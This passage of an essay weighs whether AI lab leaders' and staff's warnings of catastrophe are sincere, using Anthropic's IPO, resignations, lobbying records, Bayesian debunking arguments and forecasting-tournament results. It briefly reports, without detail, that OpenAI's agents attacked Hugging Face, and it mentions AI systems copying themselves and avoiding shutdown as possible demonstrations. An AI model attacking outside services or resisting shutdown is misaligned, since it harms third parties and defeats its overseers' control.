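Anthropic also used safety as a selling point for the shares. In a letter to investors that Ortutay quotes, the founders call the company "deeply values-driven" and say they started it largely to help the world get AI's benefits and avoid its dangers. The company presents the share sale as a step towards reducing the risks.

Anthropic also warns investors of "political backlash" over its position on safety, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*. Political Wire's *Anthropic Warns of Trump Backlash in IPO Filing* (2026) quotes Axios as reporting that the company has no plans to change its behaviour. Chakravorti adds that Anthropic expects opponents to use its public statements about risk against it in court.

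Nolan recounts that Anthropic refused to let the military use its models for every lawful purpose, because it objected to mass surveillance at home and fully autonomous weapons. In February, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using the company's technology, and the Pentagon then declared the company a supply-chain risk. A district court ruled in August that the government had retaliated unlawfully, but in September a divided appeals panel upheld the designation. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, an essay on Anthropic's plans to go public, concludes that the company paid "a real and continuing price" for one of its safety positions.

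Anthropic's costly refusal to build surveillance tools is good evidence that its leaders will give up money for a principle. It is weaker evidence about how likely they think an AI catastrophe is, because someone who thinks extinction is impossible can also refuse to build such tools.

#### Why investors didn't mind

The warnings did not keep investors away. Anthropic's shares sold for $83, above the planned range of $70 to $78, and opened 34% higher on 19 November, according to *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut* (Constantin, 2026). Investors may have ignored the warnings and bought because of the company's rapid growth, though critics could say the fear worked as advertising.

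Warning investors about extinction also gives them surprisingly little reason to avoid AI labs. Suppose they think there is a 20% chance that AI destroys civilisation, after which no investment is worth anything. If a share in an AI lab and a share in a soap company would otherwise each be worth $100, both are now worth $80 on average, so an investor who believes the warning has no reason to switch from one to the other. A warning about lawsuits or lost customers would lower only the lab's value.

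Insiders' share sales are hard to interpret. Anthropic (2026) announced that existing shareholders sold 23.6 million of the 980 million shares on offer, or about 2.4%. Dina (2026) reported in *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’* that staff could sell 10% of their holdings on the first day. An employee might sell early to enjoy the money before a catastrophe they expect within ten years, or because most of their savings are in one company.

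#### OpenAI's delay

OpenAI has not published a comparable document. *OpenAI’s IPO wait grows longer as AI safety fears mount* (Estrada, 2026) reports that the company filed confidentially for an IPO in June, and that Altman told Fortune in September that it would be unwise to go public then "given everything happening with safety". Delaying such a huge share sale would be a costly signal of concern if safety were the reason.

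OpenAI may also have had financial reasons for the delay. In June, *OpenAI may delay its IPO to 2027 to chase $1tn* (Dina, 2026) reported that the company was considering the same delay in the hope of a higher valuation. By December, OpenAI had cut a private fundraising target from $30 billion to at most $20 billion because investors were less interested than it expected, according to *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (EconoTimes, 2026). Altman may have meant what he said in September, but a company with purely financial motives could have made the same decision.

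### A resignation before the share sale

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic about seven weeks before it published the prospectus. In a post that Estrada quotes, he wrote that AI's developers sincerely thought it might kill everyone before the end of the decade, and Hubinger publicly agreed that the danger was serious. The timing fits well with the suspicion that such warnings are marketing.

However, it would have been a strange planned campaign. Coxon accused his own employer of recklessness, and Hubinger's remark that the company had no plan for controlling superintelligence was unlikely to reassure investors. Securities law also restricts how a company preparing to sell shares may promote them, so using staff to stir up publicity would have been legally risky.

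It is harder to rule out that Anthropic's leaders did nothing to start the alarm but were content to let it continue, since it made the company look both powerful and honest. But they had little choice, because punishing Hubinger would have caused a scandal and confirmed Coxon's accusation. They may therefore have tolerated the alarm because they sincerely agreed with it, because it served the company, or because they had no good alternative.

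Coxon probably gave up a lot of money. Technology companies commonly make new employees wait a year before they own any shares, and he had been at Anthropic for four months. If he had the usual terms, he left with none, about ten weeks before the shares went on sale. He gained an enormous audience, but he couldn't have counted on that, because several people had left labs with similar warnings and received far less attention.

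Hubinger kept his job, so he risked less. The best evidence of his sincerity is his consistency. He wrote his analysis, initially for colleagues, and gave his odds for particular threats long before the resignation. In late 2025 he announced that he had lowered his odds for one of those threats, which someone inflating his fears for publicity would have had little reason to do.

Evidence of what company leaders say in private comes mostly from other people, such as Coxon, who claims that executives are more frightened in private than in public. If leaders were exaggerating the risk for profit, their staff should have heard them dismiss it in private, but no prominent defector has described this.

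People who resign in protest want the public to believe the danger is real, which gives them a reason to report that even their bosses are afraid. Leaders may also shade what they say in private to suit a worried colleague. These accounts make it unlikely that most leaders are faking their concern, but we can't tell from them how much higher a leader's private estimate might be than the public one.

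### What companies have paid for safety

A company can easily promise to spend money on safety, and outsiders have trouble checking whether it does. In July 2023 OpenAI promised a new team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, to be used over four years for research on aligning superintelligence. OpenAI dissolved the team within a year. Fortune reported that the team had never received anything close to the promised share, and Jan Leike, who had led it with Sutskever, complained as he left that safety had come second to "shiny products". OpenAI probably would have treated the team differently if it had fully shared Leike's fear.

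Anthropic kept its main promise longer. In 2023 it committed to stop training more capable models if its safeguards fell behind. Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* reports that the binding commitment existed when the company was worth $4 billion, survived until it was worth $183 billion, and was gone at $380 billion, but doesn't claim that the money caused the change. A sincere company might also drop such a promise if it came to believe that stopping alone would let a less careful rival take the lead. But if Anthropic made the promise when it had little to lose, the promise was never strong evidence of its sincerity.

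Anthropic's founders have given up some money and some control. All seven have pledged to donate 80% of their wealth, which weakens the charge that they warn people in order to get rich. But a pledge gives up less than a gift does, and they keep their status and influence. The company's prospectus also describes a trust that chooses most of the board and is run by people with no financial interest in the company. Mowshowitz points out that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Outside investors have therefore given up more control than the founders have.

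#### Lobbying on binding rules

Support for a binding law should be better evidence of what a lab believes than a speech, because the law would restrict the lab even if it later changed its mind. In May 2023 Altman asked US senators to create an agency that would license the most powerful models. In 2024 OpenAI opposed California's SB 1047, a weaker measure than licensing. In May 2025 Altman told senators that requiring government approval before releasing a model would be disastrous for America's lead in AI. He may have honestly changed his mind, but his position shifted along with the political mood in Washington, and this is the clearest case of a company leader shading his statements to suit the politics.

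Anthropic's record on AI regulation is mixed. Lansing (2026) writes in *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules* that the company publicly opposed SB 1047 and later endorsed SB 53, a far weaker law. Anthropic's first letter on SB 1047, in July 2024, asked for major changes, such as removing the state's power to act against a lab before any harm had occurred. After lawmakers made some of the changes, Amodei told the governor that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but he did not endorse it. One might expect a leader who put the chance of disaster at 10% or more to push harder for a law he thought would reduce it, but Amodei may have doubted that this one would.

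Musk supported the same bill, which would have applied to his own AI company. His company was then trying to catch up with OpenAI, so a law that slowed everyone down could have suited him.

Political donations are less costly than they look. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that supports candidates who favour AI safety rules. Mowshowitz gives the company's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 as $16.8 billion, or about $183 million a day, so it would take in $20 million in less than three hours. However, the donation set Anthropic against a much larger political fund whose backers include Marc Andreessen's investment firm and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Brockman was helping to pay for a campaign against strict state laws on AI while Altman was telling the public that the danger was serious.

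### What staff have paid

Some staff have risked a far larger share of their wealth than their leaders have. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign its non-disparagement terms. He expected to lose shares that made up about 85% of his family's wealth. He kept them in the end, but his refusal is still evidence that he was sincere, because he expected to lose them.

Kokotajlo's p(doom) of 70% to 80% may have made the sacrifice easier, because retirement savings are worth less to someone who doubts they will live to use them. In the earlier example, this would make quitting easier for a sincere engineer but not for an insincere one, so it would be easier to tell them apart.

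Current employees have also taken positions against their employers. In September 2024, more than 100 current and former staff of leading AI companies publicly supported SB 1047, which OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed. Far more people signed the July 2026 letter on pacing AI, but Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed that letter, so their employees risked very little by signing it. The 2024 statement is better evidence of conviction, but its signatories warned of severe risks such as biological weapons and attacks on infrastructure, and someone could hold that view without expecting extinction.

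OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October 2026, which has probably made it riskier to speak out there. Fewer people may now do so, but those who do will be more believable.

All of this evidence comes from a few dozen people who left and a few hundred who signed something. It suggests that many safety researchers are sincere, but it doesn't show the beliefs of the thousands of engineers who neither left nor signed, because a frightened employee who needs the salary behaves the same way as a calm one.

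### Why continued building reveals so little

Critics often argue that anyone who really feared AI would stop building it. The argument would work if sincere people almost always stopped. In the earlier example, 3% of sincere engineers and 0.3% of insincere ones quit, so 97% and 99.7% stay. After seeing an engineer stay, an observer who began at 50% should put the chance of sincerity at

97 ÷ (97 + 99.7) ≈ 49%.

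Quitting is strong evidence that someone sincerely believes the risk is high, because insincere people rarely quit, but staying is only weak evidence against sincerity, because nearly everyone stays. The figures are invented, but the conclusion holds as long as most sincere people have some reason to stay. Many can believe that a less careful lab would take their place. Money, interesting work and loyalty to colleagues can also keep a frightened person in a job.

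Continued building is even weaker evidence of what the heads of labs believe. Anyone who stopped would no longer head a lab, so everyone in that group builds AI, whatever they believe. Defenders of the leaders can't use it as evidence either, because a leader who says "I build it because I fear it" keeps building, and so does one who builds it for the money.

How they build could reveal more. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as saying that Anthropic's core business plan is to have AI improve itself, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if the plan fails. Amodei wants governments to limit this same process. A sincere leader in a race might still pursue it while asking for a law that bound everyone, but so might an insincere leader who expected no such law to pass. Outsiders could tell them apart only if they saw a lab hold back a profitable model for months while its competitors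 kept going. OpenAI came closest when it paused parts of its model development after its agents attacked Hugging Face, but a company worried only about lawsuits might have paused too.

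## What a builder's estimate tells an outsider

An outsider who trusts a builder's honesty still has to decide how much weight to give the estimate, because a sincere warning can be wrong, as the biologists' 1974 warning about gene experiments was. Likewise, a warning made for profit can still be right.

### When the cause of a belief counts against it

People often dismiss a warning by explaining why someone believes it. They say, for example, that Amodei fears AI because his friends do or because fear is good for business. Philosophers call this a debunking argument, which tries to discredit a belief by describing where it came from. Naming a cause can't be enough to discredit a belief, because every belief has one. In *You just believe that because*, White (2010) gives the example of believing that his friend's new baby is a boy because he remembers that its name is Owen. The memory causes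 his belief and is also a good reason for it.

A stricter rule would reject any belief that wasn't caused at least partly by the fact it is about. The ethics handout *Epistemology of debunking II* (2026) explains White's objection that this rule fails for beliefs about the future. People reasonably expect the sun to rise tomorrow, although tomorrow's sunrise hasn't affected them yet. A future catastrophe can't have caused anyone's p(doom) either, so the rule would reject LeCun's estimate along with Amodei's.

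A better test is whether someone would have held the belief even if it were false. Bourget and Mendelovici defend a probabilistic version of this test in *Debunking Debunking*. Roughly, a justification loses its force when a person learns that they would be just as likely to have it if the belief were false. A smoke alarm that sounds every hour is no evidence of a fire, even when there is one, but an alarm that sounds for both fires and burnt toast is still some evidence.

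Commercial motives and the influence of worried communities probably make builders more likely to warn of catastrophe even when the danger is small. Evidence can still change builders' estimates, as it did when Hubinger and Dalrymple lowered theirs. If someone completely debunked a builder's warning, an outsider would return to the view they held before hearing it, but they wouldn't have learned that AI is safe.

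Reassuring statements need the same scrutiny, since Huang's company sells chips to nearly every lab. Ballantyne (2015), in *Debunking Biased Thinkers (Including Ourselves)*, examines how often people can reasonably keep their own opinion by dismissing those who disagree as biased. As his title suggests, outsiders may be biased too, for example because they can't bear to think about extinction or because they enjoy seeing technology executives embarrassed.

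### What one warning is worth

Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, puts numbers on this test. Let H be the claim that a well-informed neutral observer would put the risk of catastrophe above 10%. H is about what today's evidence supports, which can influence what builders say now. Suppose an outsider starts by giving H a 20% chance, and thinks a lab leader would warn of catastrophe with probability 60% if H is true and 20% if it is false. After one warning, the chance of H is

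(0.2 × 0.6) ÷ (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.2) ≈ 43%.

Now suppose that commercial motives, and the tendency of worried people to found AI labs, raise the chance of a warning when H is false from 20% to 50%. The same warning then lifts H only to

(0.2 × 0.6) ÷ (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.5) ≈ 23%.

The warning now makes little difference because the outsider would have expected one anyway. The table adds two other situations and shows what the outsider should think if the leader does not warn.

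| Situation | Chance of a warning if H is true | Chance of a warning if H is false | H after a warning | H after no warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders respond mainly to evidence | 60% | 20% | 43% | 11% |
| Motives and selection add many warnings | 60% | 50% | 23% | 17% |
| Leaders warn regardless of the evidence | 60% | 60% | 20% | 20% |
| Investors and lawyers discourage warnings | 30% | 5% | 60% | 16% |

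If investors and lawyers discourage warnings, fewer leaders give them, but each warning is stronger evidence. This could apply to a company preparing to sell shares, or to an employee who risks dismissal by speaking.

These figures are invented. People who argue about builders' motives are mostly arguing about how likely a warning would be if H were false. The 43% is the chance that the evidence justifies a risk estimate above 10%, not an estimate of the risk itself.

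### Ten warnings from people who share sources

If a warning is three times as likely when H is true as when it is false, one warning raises the odds of H from 1:4 to 3:4, and ten independent warnings make H almost certain (99.99%). If the chance of a warning is instead 60% when H is true and 50% when it is false, ten independent warnings raise the probability of H from 20% to about 61%.

But builders' warnings are not independent. Some of the best-known warners have worked together, read the same books and moved in the same small communities. Barnett argues that what matters is whether an outsider should have expected the experts to agree. If their agreement was certain in advance, ten experts are worth only as much as one, and H falls back from 99.99% to 43%. If the ten belong to three circles that formed their views separately, and agreement within each circle was certain, they count as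 three:

(0.25 × 3³) ÷ (1 + 0.25 × 3³) ≈ 87%.

Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, similarly warned against just counting the experts on each side. A follower who would repeat a leader's opinion whether or not it was true adds no evidence for it. Coady, in *When experts disagree*, replies that agreement between people who are not independent sometimes counts for more than Goldman allows. This seems right when followers choose carefully whom to believe. Jaan Tallinn's agreement with Yudkowsky adds some evidence because he looked for a flaw in the argument before accepting it, while a student who copies a reading group's p(doom) adds almost none.

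Barnett's test is easy to apply roughly. Anyone who knew Christiano's views in 2023 could have guessed that he would still be worried in 2026. Hinton and Bengio had long dismissed such fears, so their alarm in 2023 was much harder to predict and deserves more weight. Dalrymple's large reduction in his estimate also deserves more weight, but as evidence that the risk is lower.

### AI specialists against skilled forecasters

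Builders' estimates would deserve more weight if builders had a good forecasting record. The closest thing to a direct test is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were superforecasters, who have an outstanding record of predicting mostly geopolitical and economic events, and specialists in various threats. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) notes that the specialists typically worked in academic departments, research labs or think tanks, so probably only some of the AI specialists were builders.

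Participants first forecast alone, then discussed the questions with others of their own type, and finally argued in mixed teams before forecasting again. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, gives these medians for about 30 AI specialists and 88 superforecasters.

| Outcome caused by AI | Date | AI specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 10% of humanity dies within five years | By 2030 | 0.35% | 0.01% |
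| More than 10% of humanity dies within five years | By 2100 | 12% | 2.13% |
| Extinction, or fewer than 5,000 survivors | By 2030 | 0.02% | 0.0001% |
| Extinction, or fewer than 5,000 survivors | By 2100 | 3% | 0.38% |

Four months of argument changed participants' forecasts very little, although the organisers gave prizes for good explanations. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest that participants looked for evidence to confirm what they already believed, especially on distant questions where nobody would soon prove them wrong. Those most worried about AI overestimated how worried other people were. They also made extreme forecasts for the long run but not the short run, though this could reflect an honest belief that the danger is some way off.

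The two groups did not disagree mainly about when powerful AI would arrive. In a survey after the tournament, participants assumed that AI able to replace human labour cheaply, or something equally transformative, would exist by 2070. Under that assumption, the superforecasters' median probability of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the specialists' rose from 2% to 6%. The specialists' median fell from about nine times the superforecasters' to six times.

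Nobody could score forecasts for 2100, so the organisers rewarded people for predicting what the other participants would say. Those who did this best tended to give lower estimates of the risk. But superforecasters owed their advantage to predicting one another, and they are a small group who have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts together, so the lower estimates might not reflect better judgment.

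The Forecasting Research Institute tried again in the spring of 2023 with 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, most of whom were superforecasters. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and others in effective altruism had suggested the worried participants. Over eight weeks, the median worried participant spent 31 hours and the median sceptic 80. The worried group's median estimate of the chance of extinction or an unrecoverable collapse by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates, three credited new attention to AI risk from policymakers and the public, rather than the sceptics' arguments.

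Both groups thought AI would very probably surpass people at most economically valuable mental work by 2100. But the sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried group started from the observation that more intelligent species have often driven others to extinction. For both groups, one of the most informative questions was whether their own peers would change their minds by 2030. The institute thinks people would mostly treat such a change as a sign of new information. Responding to peers in this way is reasonable, but it makes the estimates within each group less independent.

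### How the forecasts turned out

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports early results, from when 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. It found that both specialists and superforecasters had underestimated AI progress. On four measures of that progress, specialists had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 24.6%, and superforecasters 9.7%. In July 2025, AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, an outcome that specialists had given an 8.6% chance and superforecasters 2.3%.

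Specialists may simply expect rapid progress in their own fields. They expected machines to be capturing 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air by 2024, while superforecasters expected 0.32 million and the actual figure was 0.01 million. But across all questions with known answers, specialists forecasting in their own fields were about as accurate as superforecasters.

The institute's newer project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, began in June 2025 and surveys the same people repeatedly. Its 339 experts include highly cited computer scientists, economists, policy specialists and technical staff at frontier labs (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). Most expected much slower progress than lab leaders did, and the different groups of experts largely agreed with each other. Several of their median forecasts already look too cautious.

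| Question | Median expert's forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | 75% by 2030 | 94% by September 2026 |
| AI solves, or substantially helps to solve, a Millennium Prize problem | 60% chance by 2040 | OpenAI published a model's solution to one in September 2026 |
| Longest software task, in human working time, that AI completes 80% of the time | 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 | 3.1 hours by May 2026 |

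The FrontierMath result comes from *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). The forecast about software tasks comes from *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026), whose survey was still open when AI came close to the predicted level.

Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours who sits on the panel, found that his own forecasts had also mostly been too slow. He thinks company leaders were only slightly too optimistic, and that what they expected within six months tended to take six to 18 months. But most forecasters were right to expect no large effect on employment or economic growth by now.

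Superforecasters have since moved towards the experts. Both groups rated AI's likely importance in 2040 on a ten-level scale, and 264 people answered twice, nine months apart. The superforecasters' average rose by 0.39 levels and the experts' by 0.20, which roughly halved the gap between them.

### Predicting capabilities and predicting catastrophe

Company leaders have therefore earned some trust about how fast AI will improve. Their record gives much less reason to trust them about whether it will cause a catastrophe. In the 2022 tournament, forecasters' accuracy on short-term questions had almost no correlation with their estimates of long-term risk, so identifying the most accurate forecasters wouldn't show who is right about extinction.

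The expert panel's answers also suggest that speed explains only part of the disagreement. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports that in May and June 2026, the panel's median expert gave a 5% chance that AI would cause the deaths of more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period by 2100. The estimate rose to 10% when experts assumed rapid progress by 2030 and fell to 2% when they assumed slow progress, according to the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026). Even with rapid progress, they gave such a disaster only a 1% chance by 2030 and a 5% chance by 2050. Hubinger puts extinction, a far worse outcome, above 10% within a decade. But the panel's question left out a permanent loss of control without mass deaths, and the experts answered before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July.

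Wright and colleagues explain why someone might be good at one kind of forecast and poor at another. Experts tend to give reliable probabilities when they get frequent, clear feedback, as American weather forecasters do. Builders find out within months whether a predicted ability has arrived, but they have had no such feedback about extinction. Acting on a forecast can also spoil the feedback. If governments slow AI down in response to the warnings and nothing terrible happens, people may never know whether the warnings were needed. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) likewise considers ordinary forecasting tournaments poorly suited to existential risk, because feedback comes slowly and good early indicators are hard to find.

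An outsider can therefore trust builders on one part of an estimate and not another. Suppose the outsider gives superintelligence a 20% chance of arriving within ten years and a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe if it does. That makes the risk 2%. A builder says 60% and 50%, which makes it 30%. If the outsider accepts the builder's view of progress but keeps their own view of the danger, the risk is

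0.6 × 0.1 = 6%.

The builders' track record supports raising an estimate of the risk from 2% towards 6%. Raising it further, to 30%, depends on the arguments about alignment, and few forecasts in that area have had a fair test apart from Hubinger's odds for particular threats.

AI models now make such forecasts too. In September 2026 the median forecast from four leading models was a 12.3% chance of an AI disaster on this scale by 2100, more than twice the expert panel's figure. The institute says that in July a model matched superforecasters on its test of forecasting skill. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes this because the test compares new models with human forecasts made in 2024. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) accepts that AI does as well as top human forecasters on traditional questions, but says researchers still have to learn how far the skill carries over to other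 kinds. The models' forecasts are also not independent of builders' views, because builders trained the models, probably on text that includes builders' own warnings.

### Evidence that would separate the explanations

Besides surveying lab staff before and after they first use a new model, researchers could collect the evidence in the table.

| Evidence | What would suggest that the concern is well founded | What would suggest another influence |
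|---|---|---|
| Anonymous estimates from all of a lab's staff, by role | Engineers who train models are almost as worried as safety researchers | Only safety researchers are worried, which suggests selection |
| Named and anonymous estimates from the same people | The two figures match | Higher named figures suggest status or commercial motives, and lower ones suggest fear of the employer |
| Yearly estimates from the same people, including after they leave | Estimates follow new evidence about AI | Estimates change when people change jobs or sell their shares |
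| Estimates from people with nothing to gain, such as retired engineers without shares | They are as high as those of current staff with similar knowledge | They are much lower, which suggests money, status or workplace culture |
| Estimates before people allow for their colleagues' views | People reach similar figures separately | Figures vary widely and converge only after discussion, which suggests deference |
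| Advance statements of what would lower an estimate | People lower it when that evidence arrives | They find reasons not to, which suggests loyalty to a group or a reputation |

Researchers should also ask builders for an estimate that assumes all the labs slow down together, to measure how much of their fear comes from the race between labs.

None of these results would be decisive alone. Safety researchers could have good reason to be the most concerned, because they know the most about how models fail, and retired engineers may be calmer because they haven't seen the latest models. It would be much harder to find other explanations for several results that supported the same conclusion.

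Questioning the 22 participants from 2023 again would be especially useful. The sceptics had said that real demonstrations of dangerous abilities, such as an AI system copying itself and avoiding shutdown, would persuade them more than theory. The attack on Hugging Face was at least a step toward such a demonstration. The expert panel could run several of the other tests with little extra work, since it already surveys the same people repeatedly, but it would need to recruit many more staff from frontier labs and report their answers separately.
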